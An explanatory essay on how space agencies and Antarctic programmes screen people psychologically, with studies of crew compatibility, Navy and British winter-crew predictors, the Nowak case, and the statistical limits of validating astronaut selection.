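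More than 22,500 people applied in ESA's next round, in 2021–22. The agency invited 1,361 of them to a day of cognitive, coordination and personality tests, and just over 400 of those to interviews and group exercises. It selected 17: five career astronauts, 11 reserves, and one man with a physical disability who would help the agency study whether someone like him could fly.

Japan's space agency has come closest to testing applicants in the conditions they would face. It kept them in an isolation and confinement facility for a week while it assessed their teamwork and performance. A week is long enough for people to get tired and stop trying to impress the assessors. But experienced astronauts believe that anyone can get along for two weeks. If they are right, a one-week test will catch applicants who are obviously hard to live with but miss those who wear their colleagues down over months.

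Soviet selectors relied on isolation tests from the start. They shut the first cosmonauts, one at a time, in a soundproof chamber for ten days or more, whereas the isolation test for NASA's Mercury candidates lasted three hours. Soviet psychologists also developed tests of crew compatibility. One used a device called the homeostat, in which each person's control also moved the others' dials. A group could bring all the dials to their targets only if its members adjusted to one another, and the psychologists could see which groups succeeded and how quickly.

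The homeostat tests a group, while most of the methods described so far test one person at a time. NASA hires individuals and puts them into crews years later, so it can't check compatibility at selection and has to choose people who would get along with almost anyone. It would have the same difficulty with a Mars crew unless it selected the crew together. Landon and colleagues note that no space agency yet assesses applicants for the particular demands of a Mars mission, such as delayed communication. They expect selection for these missions could begin within 10 to 15 years.

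### Tidy and considerate

Small group living climbed the experts' list, but until recently NASA had no direct way to measure it in a working crew. Landon, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *When people start getting real*, present a short questionnaire for this, the Group Living Skills Survey. It consists of six statements about a crewmate or a whole crew, and respondents say how far they agree with each. The first five ask whether the person or crew

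- is clean and tidy with personal items
- is clean and tidy with work items
- uses humour appropriately
- appreciates other people's knowledge, skills and abilities
- is considerate of other people's preferences.

The sixth asks whether the respondent would want the same crewmate or crew on another mission. The idea comes from Russian isolation studies, in which researchers asked crew members a similar question about each other.

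Tidiness matters in an astronaut because the station is cluttered after decades of use, and a tool left out can delay an emergency repair or float into a colleague. Private sleeping quarters on the station are about the size of a telephone booth, and NASA's smaller Orion capsule has none. One station astronaut described a colleague who left cables dangling in the middle of a module, and thought such little things decided whether work was easy or hard.

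The researchers tested the survey on 83 people in 24 teams, on missions of 45 to 240 days. Twenty-three were astronauts on the space station, and the rest were volunteers in two sealed habitats, 48 in Houston and 12 in Moscow. Volunteers repeated the survey every 10 or 20 days, and astronauts about every 30. The answers to the first five statements fell into two clusters, which the researchers named "tidy" and "considerate". A crew member can be one without the other, although the two usually go together.

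Crews with better group living scores were also more cohesive. In a statistical model that already included the mission day and the series of missions, the group living score explained a further 40 percentage points of the variation in willingness to fly together again, 28 in cohesion and 8 in team performance. These figures probably overstate the effect of group living, because the same people supplied the scores and the outcomes at about the same time, and a crew having a good week would tend to rate everything highly. The weak link with performance suggests that an untidy crew can still get its work done, at least over a few months.

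So far the survey describes existing crews and has not become a test for applicants. Astronauts on the station rate only the crew as a whole, partly to save time and partly because they don't traditionally evaluate one another. Selectors therefore lack the individual ratings that would help show whether they had chosen well.

### Lisa Nowak and the yearly check

New astronaut candidates train for nearly two years before they can fly, and many then wait much longer. In 2010, astronauts averaged eight years of training before a space station mission (NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Astronaut Corps*, 2010). A person can change a great deal in that time, but until 2008 NASA had no routine way of detecting such changes except in astronauts assigned to long missions.

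Lisa Nowak, a Navy captain whom NASA selected in 1996, flew on the Shuttle in July 2006, and colleagues said she had trained and performed very well. In February 2007 she drove from Houston to Orlando to confront a woman who had begun dating Bill Oefelein, a fellow astronaut in whom Nowak was romantically interested. She followed the woman to an airport car park, wearing a wig and a trench coat, and attacked her with pepper spray. Police charged her with attempted kidnapping and other offences. CBS News reported that she later pleaded guilty to burglary and misdemeanour battery and received a year's probation.

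Two days after the arrest, NASA (2007) announced a review of how it screened astronauts and whether it had missed any warning signs. SpaceRef's *NASA JSC Internal Assessment of Medical Practices after Nowak Incident* (2007) reproduces the result. Applicants took four to six hours of standardised tests and had two interviews of two hours each. After selection, flight surgeons examined every astronaut once a year and could refer anyone who worried them, but Shuttle crews had no further psychiatric assessment. The reviewers checked Nowak's medical records and interviewed people who had worked with her. Some remembered that she had been rude at an event in New York, or a little disappointed when someone else got a place on a later flight. The reviewers concluded that nothing could have predicted what she did.

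NASA also commissioned a committee of outside specialists, mostly doctors from the armed forces and other federal agencies. In its *Report to the Administrator* (2007), the committee agreed that neither initial screening nor repeated evaluation can predict an "act of passion", but it thought evaluations could identify people at higher risk early enough to help them. It was much more critical of the system than the internal reviewers had been. Astronauts who weren't preparing for a long mission had no further psychological evaluation during their careers. Nobody the committee interviewed knew of an astronaut who had ever sought psychological help. Astronauts and staff feared that colleagues would shun them for reporting their own or someone else's problems.

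The committee also found that NASA "rarely and inconsistently" used its suitability data in choosing astronauts. This is hard to reconcile with Picano and Holland's figures, in which no one with a low rating had been selected since 2004. The board may have rejected the low-rated applicants for reasons unrelated to their ratings.

In *Astronaut Screening Process Sound, Former NASA Psychiatrist Says*, Terence McGuire, NASA's lead psychiatrist for human spaceflight until the mid-1990s, opposed a yearly psychological exam. He thought the existing screening and medical care should catch problems before they became serious. His argument depends on astronauts telling their doctors when something is wrong, and the committee's interviews suggest they mostly didn't.

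Nowak's case is evidence against relying on a single assessment, but only weak evidence that NASA's original screening was bad. When NASA wanted to know what had happened to her since her 1996 screening, it had to ask her colleagues what they remembered. She may have been well in 1996, and one arrest among several hundred astronauts over several decades is about what you might expect from any carefully chosen group.

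NASA added a 30-minute behavioural evaluation to the annual medical examination from October 2008. In March 2009 it also required a psychiatrist to decide every year whether each astronaut was fit to fly. The Inspector General's auditors confirmed that NASA had issued these rules but didn't check medical records to see whether the evaluations had taken place.

Astronauts now have yearly evaluations throughout their careers. Before a long mission, they also have interviews about 12 months, six months and one month ahead of launch. In orbit, they take a half-hour test of mental sharpness every 30 days and talk privately with a psychologist or psychiatrist every two weeks. Three more interviews follow in the weeks after landing. Even so, *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders*, a NASA evidence report, says that crew members could still develop serious behavioural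 problems after excellent selection.

The right interval between checks depends on how fast the person experiences time. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would experience a century between annual evaluations and nearly four years between fortnightly talks. To match the fortnightly talks that astronauts in orbit get, its operators would have to check on it about every three and a half hours.

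## How do Antarctic programmes choose winter crews, and do the tests work?

Antarctic programmes depend heavily on what they learn about people before the last plane leaves, because nobody can fly a psychiatrist to a winter station for regular checks. The US Navy, which built and supplied the American stations, asked crews how every man had performed over the winter, and its psychologists compared the answers with what they had recorded about him beforehand. NASA long refused to let researchers make this kind of comparison. Britain later ran a cleaner trial, in which the people choosing the crews never saw the test scores.

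### Two interviews and a pile of questionnaires

Psychologists began giving questionnaires to American winter crews in 1957–58, and in 1962 the Navy set up a fuller research programme to develop selection criteria, according to *A Review of Psychological Studies in the U. S. Antarctic Programme* (1988). Eric Gunderson worked on the programme at the Navy's neuropsychiatric research unit in San Diego. His *Selection for Antarctic Service* (1966) describes how the system worked a few years later.

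A Navy volunteer needed two more years of service, no history of debt or domestic problems, a recommendation from his commanding officer and excellent health. About 1,500 men applied for the 1965 expedition, and fewer for the next two. The smallest stations had only eight or nine people in winter, and each needed a cook, a radio operator and someone with medical training, so examiners had to rank applicants within each trade. For 1966, 42 hospital corpsmen (the Navy's medics) applied for three places at the small stations, but the examiners had much less choice among electronics technicians.

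Each man filled in a booklet about his life and then had separate interviews with a psychologist and a psychiatrist. The psychologist asked how he had got on in the past with his family, at school, in marriage and in the service, and how he had handled crises such as a death in the family. The psychiatrist concentrated on the man's present life, including his last posting, marriage, friendships and reasons for wanting to go. Gunderson's example of a worrying case is a young petty officer who volunteers while his wife is pregnant and emotionally dependent on him. The two examiners filled in their forms independently, then agreed on a joint rating and a recommendation.

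Their first aim was to reject men with a serious disorder. Gunderson thought the grounds for rejection were obvious, and listed paranoid symptoms, severe anxiety and open hostility, along with "homosexual tendencies", which the Navy of the time treated as disqualifying. For some expeditions, the examiners rejected 10 to 15% of candidates for psychiatric reasons, several times NASA's historical rate of 2%. Their second aim was to judge how well each remaining man would work and live in a small isolated group, which Gunderson admitted they could do only in part.

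The men also answered two long questionnaires. The Deep Freeze Opinion Survey, named after the Navy's Antarctic operations, had 133 items about a man's attitude to the assignment, his own character and the traits he would like in a close friend. The other, FIRO-B, measured how much each man wanted to include other people, control them and show them affection, and how much he wanted them to do the same to him.

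In the early years, psychologists relied on the Rorschach test, in which a person describes what he sees in ink blots, while psychiatrists held interviews. Gunderson compared the two methods in *Adaptation to Extreme Environments* (1966). At McMurdo, the psychologists' ratings had no reliable relation to how supervisors later judged the men, while the psychiatrists' ratings correlated with those judgements at 0.26. At the small stations, neither group could predict performance over three expeditions.

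The Navy then gave its examiners detailed information about station life and had the psychologists hold interviews too. In the next expedition, 19 of 76 correlations between examiners' ratings and later performance passed a lenient test of significance, when about eight would have passed by chance. Those 19 were mostly between 0.2 and 0.33. Only 61 men took part, but the psychiatrists' predictions also improved, even though they had already been holding interviews, which suggests that the briefing helped. Gunderson concluded that the Navy was right to drop the ink blots and that teaching examiners about the job was useful.

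### How the crews rated one another

Gunderson had to check these predictions against the crew's own opinions. He couldn't use mental breakdown as the criterion, because it was "extremely rare" among men who had passed screening. He also couldn't hold the men to a common standard of work, since the cook and the radio operator did different jobs, and there was no outside observer to watch them.

The question he considered most meaningful was which men a crew member would choose to serve with again in the Antarctic. Researchers put it to the supervisors and crews of seven small stations, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.63. They also had supervisors rate every man on a list of traits, and looked for groups of traits that went together. They found three:

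- emotional stability, which combined emotional control with acceptance of authority
- task motivation (later "task ability"), which combined industriousness with a drive to achieve
- social compatibility, which combined being likeable with being easy to get along with.

Together, the three scores correlated at 0.89 with the answers about serving together again. Without social compatibility, the correlation fell to 0.75, so competence and calm alone did not fully predict who would be a welcome colleague for a second winter.

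Later crews rated one another directly. Each man named the five people who were best at their jobs, the five who were calmest and the five who were easiest to get along with, and his own score on each quality was the number of people who named him. Supervisors rated everyone on similar qualities at the beginning, middle and end of the winter. (At a station of nine, naming five of your eight colleagues says little about any of them, so the scores were probably least informative at the smallest stations.)

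Ratings of the three qualities overlapped a great deal. In one year, supervisors' ratings of stability and compatibility correlated at 0.78, while supervisors' and crew members' ratings of the same quality correlated at only 0.45 to 0.64. Men whom people liked seem to have got good marks for everything, which limits how well a test of any particular trait could do.

### 657 men

Gunderson first tried to predict these ratings with formulas that combined six to nine facts about each man, drawn from his life history, interviews and questionnaires. Their predictions correlated at 0.64 to 0.75 with the five ratings he used, which included leadership and overall effectiveness. These are remarkably high correlations, equivalent to explaining 41 to 56% of the variation. But he picked the facts from a long list using data on about a hundred men, and a formula made that way usually fits those men better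 than the next crew. The formulas still predicted three of the ratings in another expedition, though he doesn't give the size of the correlations.

Three decades later, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues published a much larger analysis in *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, using the Navy's records of 657 men who had wintered at eight stations between 1963 and 1974. Their predictors were each man's background and questionnaire answers from screening, and the latitude, altitude and temperature of his station. They left out the interviewers' ratings. The outcomes included the combined ratings by peers and supervisors from the end of winter. The table gives the main links between the questionnaire scores and these end-of-winter ratings.

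| Men who scored higher at screening on | got |
|---|---|
| Boredom | lower ratings for task ability, stability, compatibility and overall performance |
| Wanting affection from others | lower ratings for the same four |
| Need for order | lower ratings for stability and leadership |
| Need for achievement | lower ratings for compatibility |
| Wanting efficient friends | lower ratings for stability |
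| Motivation for the assignment | lower ratings for leadership |
| Wanting optimistic friends | higher ratings for stability and compatibility |
| Need to control others | higher ratings for leadership |

All of these links were weak, with standardised coefficients below about 0.2. (A coefficient of 0.2 means that a man one standard deviation higher on the trait got ratings about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, other things being equal.) In *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments*, a companion paper on the same men, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues used three outcomes: overall performance, how often colleagues named a man as an ideal winterer, and his own reports of depressive symptoms. Together, the predictors they measured accounted for 9 to 17% of the variation in each outcome.

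That is equivalent to a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.41, enough to pick the better of two men about 60 to 63% of the time. These figures overstate how well the questionnaires predict, because they include the effect of the station, such as its latitude, which can't help a selector choose between men. Roughly twenty predictors unrelated to the outcome would also explain about 3% of the variation among 657 men by chance.

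The strongest link between demographics and performance may come from the rating method. Military men got better ratings than civilians for task ability, compatibility and overall performance, but they also made up most of the crews, so they had more friends among the raters. In *Antarctic Space Analog Program*, their final report to NASA, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of such characteristics depends on how common they are in the group.

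### Too eager, too tidy

Orderly, ambitious and highly motivated men got worse ratings, even though employers usually look for such people and conscientiousness is one of the personality traits that best predict performance in ordinary jobs. In the companion paper, low conscientiousness predicted better results on more than one measure.

Palinkas and colleagues suggest that an Antarctic station frustrates people like this because equipment breaks, messages go astray and parts are hard to find in a store with no computerised inventory. Someone who has to finish a project on schedule will spend much of the winter annoyed, while someone who lowers his expectations will be easier to live with. They suggest that the result for affection also reflects station conditions, since everyone in a crowded station tries to protect some private space and people hesitate to take on a colleague's troubles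 when they have the same ones.

These explanations came after the results, but some earlier findings support them. Gunderson found that the Navy men who expressed the most enthusiasm for the expedition at screening later got worse ratings for stability, motivation and compatibility. He thought they had unrealistic hopes and were disappointed, and that a little pessimism was healthier. Among the Seabees, the Navy's construction workers, the need for achievement correlated at −0.43 with social compatibility. Agreeing with "The harder the job, the better I like it" was nearly as bad a sign. It's also possible that the questionnaire measured how hard a man was trying to impress the Navy rather than how much he wanted to work.

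Gunderson also found that the effect of having many hobbies and interests depended on the size of the station. Men with many interests got better ratings than others at McMurdo, which had clubs and a choice of activities. They got worse ratings at the small stations, presumably because they had to give most of their interests up. A selection test validated at McMurdo could therefore have favoured the wrong men for a small station such as the South Pole.

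A recent German study suggests the same about ambition. Goerke, Marggraf-Micheel and colleagues (2024), in *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments*, compared the personality scores of 68 volunteers in bed-rest studies, in which people lie down for long periods to imitate the effects of weightlessness, with staff ratings of their suitability. The staff rated volunteers with low achievement motivation, low aggressiveness and low empathy as more suitable. Bed rest is a poor match for an Antarctic winter, but both leave people with little to accomplish and no way to hurry.

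A fast emulation might be in a similar position. Waiting for people outside to answer a question or build something could take months of its own time, and an emulation whose template had a strong need to get things done might suffer. This is only a guess based on weak correlations among sailors.

### "Few, if any, traits"

Palinkas and colleagues concluded that "few, if any, traits" are much use for predicting how well someone will do over the winter. They put more weight on conditions at the station than on stable personality. Their argument rests partly on a separate study of 119 men and women who wintered in 1989. In that study, several features of personality and coping were correlated with depressive symptoms measured at the same time. But of the measurements taken before departure, only depressive symptoms independently predicted who would have them late in the winter. Someone's way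 of coping at home may not work at the South Pole, where they can't go for a drive or visit a friend.

But the same researchers were much more optimistic elsewhere. They called the companion paper an important first step towards select-in criteria, and their final report describes the ideal candidate for a long mission as having little need for achievement, order or affection. An Antarctic working group used the findings to recommend a select-in approach that looks for low neuroticism and low extraversion. The final report also recommends highly motivated leaders, which contradicts the analysis of the 657 men, where high motivation was linked to lower leadership ratings. Gunderson's earlier results agree with that analysis.

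### The British panel

The British Antarctic Survey used no psychological tests. Its selectors relied on an interview, a thorough medical examination and the judgement of people who had wintered themselves. *Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis* (Orre, Eriksen and colleagues, 2005), an interim report in Norwegian on the British trial, lists the panel's reasons for turning people down. The most common was that other candidates suited the post better (59 cases), followed by being unable to do the job (42). The panel cited "personality" in 20 cases, fitting in badly with others in 10, and being unable to adapt to Antarctica in only five.

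This let researchers run a fair test. From 1999, applicants filled in nine standard psychological questionnaires before they met the panel. Their answers went to Bergen in Norway in sealed envelopes, identified by number instead of name, and the researchers did not show the selectors the scores. After the winter, each station commander assessed how well the crew members had adapted. The British scores therefore had no influence on who went, whereas every man in the American records had passed a screening that used the same kind of information as the predictors.

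The final results cover 348 applicants. Grant, Eriksen and colleagues (2007), in *Psychological selection of Antarctic personnel*, found almost no agreement between the test scores and the panel's choices. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.20 in every comparison. The panel and the tests were measuring different things, but this doesn't show which was better.

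Grant and colleagues give the results from commanders' reports on 140 winterers as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. If one in ten low scorers adapted exceptionally well (odds of 1 to 9), an odds ratio of 5.2 would mean that about 37% of high scorers did.

- People whom commanders considered exceptionally well adapted were more likely to score high on openness to experience (odds ratio 5.2) and on emotion-focused coping (2.7). They also had fewer health complaints (0.3).
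- People with a poor rating were more likely to score high on defensive hostility (4.2) and less likely to score high on emotion-focused coping (0.3).

Many of a winter crew's problems can't be solved until the planes return, so it makes sense that people who can calm themselves down would do well. Calming yourself down is a form of emotion-focused coping, which means managing how you feel about a problem. Psychologists often regard this as less healthy than problem-focused coping, which means trying to fix the problem.

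Women succeeded in the job more often than men, but the panel was less likely to choose them. The panel may have set a higher standard for women, so that those who met it were better on average. Men and women may also have applied for different jobs, and the panel often rejected people because it had no job for them. About 20% of the applicants in the interim report were women, so the number of women who wintered must have been small.

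The published counts of successful applicants don't match. Grant and colleagues say they compared the scores of "those selected (n = 177)" with the commanders' reports, but elsewhere they count 121 accepted and 227 not accepted. In the interim report, 140 of 290 applicants were counted as selected, but only 91 of those had a definite place for the winter. The others were going for the summer or were reserves. The two final figures could both be right if the larger includes these people and the smaller leaves them out. That would still not explain why there are 140 reports on winter adaptation but only 121 people accepted.

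### Where the two studies disagree

Grant and colleagues concluded that adding the tests would improve the odds of choosing good performers and reduce the odds of choosing poor ones. This seems to contradict the "few, if any, traits" finding, even though Palinkas worked on both studies.

Much of the disagreement disappears if you put the results on the same scale, using a standard approximation that turns odds ratios into correlations. (Multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π to get *d*, the gap between the groups in standard deviations. The correlation is then *d*/√(*d*² + 4).) The odds ratio of 5.2 for openness becomes a correlation of about 0.41, the 4.2 for hostility becomes 0.37, and the 2.7 for coping becomes 0.26. Squaring these gives 7 to 17% of the variation, almost exactly the range that Palinkas and colleagues found among the 657 men. The conversion is rough, because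 it assumes bell curves and groups of similar size, but the British effects are clearly similar in size to theirs. One team decided that effects of this size were too weak to be useful, and the other decided that they would help.

Taken literally, the British results are still somewhat stronger, since a single trait explains about as much as the whole set of American predictors. There are two reasons to expect them to shrink. First, few people were rated at the extremes. In the interim report, commanders rated 9 of 74 winterers as exceptionally well adapted and 11 as poorly or very poorly adapted. The same proportions among 140 would be about 17 and 21 people, so a few different ratings could change an odds ratio a lot. Second, nine questionnaires produce dozens of scores, and the few that stand out will usually include some that do so by chance. Gunderson's formulas had the same problem.

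In the interim report, Orre and colleagues also used a questionnaire to sort applicants into three profiles that psychologists had developed for pilots. "Right stuff" people are ambitious and considerate, "wrong stuff" people are competitive and inconsiderate, and "no stuff" people have little drive. Commanders judged that 12 of the 27 "right stuff" winterers (44%) had adapted very or exceptionally well, compared with 14 of the 37 "no stuff" winterers (38%) and 2 of the 10 "wrong stuff" winterers (20%). The raw counts could suggest that commanders preferred "no stuff" winterers, but that group was larger to begin with. If anything, the shares follow the order that the questionnaire predicts, though with groups this small the differences could easily be chance.

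A better check is whether the same traits recur in results from different crews, and most don't. The study of the 657 men didn't measure openness, and the need for order or affection doesn't stand out in the British results. French research described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, found that Antarctic staff who scored low on extraversion did better on mental and motor tasks. But among Goerke and colleagues' bed-rest volunteers, the extraverts adapted better socially.

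Hostility is a more consistent predictor. In *Prediction of Adjustment to the Antarctic*, a study of 109 men who wintered in 1957, men whom examiners had rated low on overt hostility were among those with the best prospects. Gunderson's interviewers predicted best when they judged how well a man controlled his aggression, and in the British trial defensive hostility distinguished the poor performers. The three samples come from two countries and span nearly half a century, and in two of them the evidence came from examiners' judgements instead of questionnaires.

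Low mood before departure is the other recurring sign. It predicted depression in the American winterers of 1989. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms* studied Japanese wintering parties and found that mild depressive symptoms and neuroticism before departure were the only predictors of later depression. Low neuroticism was also one of the better predictors among the 657 men.

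The tests seem better at identifying people who will struggle than people who will thrive. Openness would be an exception if its link to doing well held up in new crews. Even a modest warning sign is useful to a programme with plenty of applicants, because rejecting a few good people does it little harm. But acting on it would mean giving up some of the panel's preferred candidates, and in a crew of twelve, a good plumber who is slightly hostile may still be a better choice than a pleasant person who can't do the job.

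According to *The Psychologist*, the British Antarctic Survey still avoids psychometric tests and psychiatric screening. Other programmes, including the one at Concordia, do screen their crews psychologically, but they publish little about their exact methods, so it's hard to tell how much any of them now relies on questionnaires.

### Disorders after screening

About 5% of American winterers develop symptoms that meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder and are serious enough to need treatment, according to Palinkas. This rate is no higher than in the general population, but the winterers had all passed a psychiatric screening that excludes anyone with a history of such disorders or a high risk of one.

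At the South Pole, a rate of 5% among 50 people means an average of two or three cases each winter. If each person's risk were independent, a crew of twelve would have a 46% chance of at least one case, and a crew of four about a 19% chance. The risks probably aren't independent, since one person's depression affects everyone who has to cover their work.

Milder symptoms are far more common. Of the people interviewed at McMurdo after the 1989 winter, 64% reported trouble sleeping, 62% had felt depressed, 52% had difficulty with concentration or memory, and 48% were more irritable than usual. Most could still do their jobs. A medical officer from one winter described two exceptions, both of whom had serious family problems at home that they could do nothing about. Their attention and memory were so poor that others had to take over their work, and they left on the first flights.

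Some evidence about the longer term is reassuring. Palinkas compared 328 Navy men who had wintered at small stations with 2,396 volunteers who had passed the same screening but served elsewhere. Over an average of just over five years afterwards, the winterers had 20% fewer first admissions to hospital. They also had 36% fewer for mental disorders, although a difference of that size could be chance in a group this small. Wintering may not be the reason for their better health. The Navy had more qualified volunteers than places, and if it sent the ones its examiners liked best, the winterers may have been healthier from the start.

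None of this shows how many disorders the screening prevents, because there is no comparable group of Americans who wintered without it. The British stations might have provided a comparison group, since their crews had a medical examination but no psychiatric screening. But some members of those crews left early or were sent home during the trial, and the British Antarctic Survey, to protect their anonymity, did not tell the researchers whether the reasons were disciplinary, physical or psychological.

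## Why is astronaut selection hard to validate?

The Antarctic researchers could compare what examiners knew about several hundred people with how those people later got through a winter. Nobody has done this for astronauts on a similar scale. There are few astronauts, space agencies keep test results secret, and for decades NASA did not let researchers record how well its astronauts did their jobs. Applicants who failed the tests never flew, so nobody can find out whether rejecting them was right.

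### Missing records

In 1962, NASA barred researchers from collecting data on astronauts' job performance and restricted the data they already had. Harrison and Fiedler, citing a 1994 history by the psychiatrist Patricia Santy, write in Vakoch's book that NASA confiscated the psychiatric and psychological data from Project Mercury and told researchers they could publish nothing beyond the incomplete results in an obscure interim report. Santy thought this turned astronauts' ordinary reluctance to take part in psychological research into "outright hostility".

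NASA's reasons for doing this are not entirely clear. Confidentiality was a growing concern, and comparisons between astronauts could have hurt morale. Santy believes NASA feared the information would damage the agency.

In 1989 psychologists began trying to validate NASA's new select-in criteria, but a NASA ban still prevented them from comparing applicants' scores with later performance. An Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the selection process in 2001 and found little sign that anyone had systematically analysed the interview and test data, or even compared the measures with one another.

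Secrecy protects astronauts' privacy as well as preventing coaching. Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution*, mention confidentiality as a concern in publishing astronauts' personality and performance data. There are so few astronauts that a reader could probably recognise one from little more than their sex, role and number of spacewalks. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the agencies' claims about their own methods.

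Lifting the ban might not have been enough. In NASA's evidence review, Landon and colleagues point out that Russian researchers have long collected personality data on cosmonauts but still can't say what score an applicant should need. They suggest the Russians studied too few people or had poor measures of performance.

It is also hard to decide what good performance is. Counting errors is of limited use, though it seems objective, because astronauts rarely make them and usually correct them before anything goes wrong. Some teams also fall short of their objectives without making a visible error, while others do brilliantly despite several. NASA has begun collecting standard measures from astronauts before, during and after long missions, including cohesion, team performance and group living, but it had published none of these data by 2022.

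### Rejected applicants never fly

A test that predicts who will do well in space might still look useless in the astronauts' records because of range restriction. Choosing people by their scores narrows the range of scores among those selected, so the correlation between scores and performance is smaller among them than it would be in the whole pool.

If a selection test correlates at 0.3 with performance among all applicants and the agency takes only the top 10% of scorers, the correlation among those selected falls to about 0.13. This happens because the standard deviation of their scores is only about 41% of the applicant pool's. (The new correlation is *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²), where *r* is the original correlation and *u* is that 41%.) To have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.13 from zero, a researcher would need about 480 astronauts, more than NASA has selected since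 1959. If six astronauts a year returned from long missions with usable ratings, collecting that many would take 80 years.

NASA's suitability rating has this problem in an extreme form. According to Picano and Holland's figures, NASA has chosen nobody with a low rating since 2004, so there are no low-rated astronauts from that period whose performance could show whether a low rating predicts trouble.

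The pool of candidates narrows before anyone is tested. *Personality determinants of professional culture*, a study of astronauts, pilots and physicians, compares 259 astronaut applicants with 344 undergraduates. The two groups differed in achievement motivation and neuroticism, and the study's proposed explanation is partly that certain people are drawn to a profession. Even if a trait matters a great deal, it can't explain why some applicants do better than others when nearly all of them are alike on it.

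Statisticians can correct for range restriction if they know how widely scores varied among all applicants and if the relation between score and performance is linear. Agencies rarely publish the variation in applicants' scores, and the relation may not be linear. The cleaner solution is to choose people without looking at their scores, as the British Antarctic Survey did. To do the same, a space agency would have to fly some people its own psychologists considered unsuitable, and it's hard to imagine one agreeing to that.

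### Ratings of working astronauts

Rose and colleagues eventually had peers and supervisors rate individual NASA astronauts, and reported the results in *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness* (1993). The ratings were reliable and the methods agreed fairly well, so researchers could collect usable performance data once astronauts and their managers cooperated.

The next year, in *Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness* (1994), Rose and colleagues compared personality scores with effectiveness for 65 astronauts. Five scales were related to effectiveness in one form or another. More effective astronauts tended to be

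- less impatient and irritable
- less egotistical
- less open to new ideas and experiences
- more agreeable
- more subordinate and gullible.

The last result is odd, since the questionnaire treats being subordinate and gullible as faults. Perhaps people who go along with others get good ratings from colleagues because they are pleasant to work with. That would be a weakness in the ratings, because a crew also needs someone who will object to a bad decision.

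In the graphs, astronauts who scored high on an undesirable trait such as impatience appeared at every level of effectiveness, but those who scored low appeared only among the most effective. The scores were therefore better at identifying strong performers than weak ones. This is almost the reverse of the Antarctic pattern, in which tests seemed better at identifying people who would struggle. Rejecting every impatient applicant would exclude many good astronauts, but a selector with plenty of patient applicants could prefer them.

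A sample of 65 astronauts is too small to estimate a correlation precisely. If the measured correlation were 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.06 to 0.51. For a single astronaut class of 12, it would run from −0.33 to 0.75. Relating many scales to several kinds of effectiveness also makes it more likely that some correlations will appear by chance. And because these people were already astronauts, they had less reason than applicants to give flattering answers, so the same questionnaire might work less well at selection.

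A second study from 1994, by McFadden and colleagues, used the "right stuff" profile that Norwegian researchers later tried on British winterers. In Landon and colleagues' summary of this research, the profile's positive traits were associated with effectiveness on teamwork tasks, and astronauts who fitted the profile were better at both group living and their jobs. The profile requires low scores on the negative traits, which is consistent with Rose's results for egotism and impatience but not with the result for being subordinate and gullible. The two studies may well have used many of the same astronauts, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

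### Careers as evidence

Another way around the missing ratings is to use the public record of an astronaut's career. Musson and Keeton did this in 2011 with more than 15 years of personality and career data from the Shuttle era. Landon and colleagues report that the astronauts scored low on neuroticism, moderately on extraversion, and very high on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The links with their careers were few:

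- Commanders scored lower on openness than other astronauts.
- More neurotic astronauts waited longer for their first flight.
- More open astronauts made fewer spacewalks.
- No trait was related to the number of flights, or to working as CapCom, the person in mission control who talks to the crew.

Five traits and five career outcomes make 25 possible links. About one would be significant at the usual threshold by chance alone, and three are reported here. That is slightly encouraging, but any one of the three could be a fluke.

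A bigger problem with using careers is that managers assign first flights, so a short wait shows that managers wanted to fly someone but little about how the flight went. Rose and colleagues' 1993 study found that flights went mainly to astronauts with more seniority and to those whose peers rated them as competent. Peer ratings of how good they were to live with made no difference, and neither did supervisors' ratings. So career records can't test whether NASA is good at selecting for group living.

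Being selected is an even weaker criterion. *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection* tests, among other things, whether personality predicted whom NASA chose, using questionnaires that 259 finalists filled in between 1989 and 1995. This comparison measures how far the questionnaires agreed with the selection board, which could have been wrong.

Low neuroticism is the best-supported result. Musson and Keeton found lower neuroticism in astronauts who flew sooner, and it was among the better predictors in the American Antarctic records. A 1995 study by Kass and colleagues also linked astronauts' emotional stability to social cohesion.

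### Low openness in orbit, high openness in Antarctica

The findings on openness are the hardest to reconcile. The effective astronauts in Rose's study scored low on it, as did Shuttle commanders, but the exceptionally well adapted winterers in the British Antarctic trial scored high. A programme that based its selection on one group's results would select against the people that the other group's results favour.

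The jobs may explain the difference. Shuttle flights lasted a week or two, and every hour was planned in advance with mission control. A person who prefers familiar procedures would do well there. An Antarctic winter has months with little news and few planned events, and a person with wide curiosity has more ways to fill them. If this is right, a flight to Mars would resemble both jobs, with long quiet stretches between a few tightly planned operations.

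A study by Corneliussen and colleagues of ten Danish soldiers at two remote stations in Greenland gives this a little support. The men's main work was keeping an airstrip open. The researchers single out one man whom supervisors rated as excellent. He scored 53 for openness, on a scale where the average is 50, and 71 for conscientiousness, about two standard deviations above average. In Antarctica, by contrast, the least conscientious Americans did better. One case can't establish a pattern, but a conscientious person may be happier at a station with a clear daily task than at one where projects stall for lack of parts.

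The two groups also had different judges. Fellow astronauts and supervisors rated the Americans as professionals, mostly on the ground, while a station commander judged how well each British winterer had adapted. Astronauts may have preferred colleagues who thought as they did. Low openness doesn't seem to be just a pilot's trait, even though many Shuttle commanders were military pilots. Commanders and pilots almost never made Shuttle spacewalks, so if pilots were the less open group, spacewalkers should have been more open than average. Musson and Keeton found that spacewalkers were less open.

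Selection could also have produced the astronaut result. If NASA's board sometimes took a fascinating candidate with a slightly weaker technical record, openness and effectiveness would be negatively related among the astronauts even if they were unrelated among the applicants. Nobody has published the data needed to test this.

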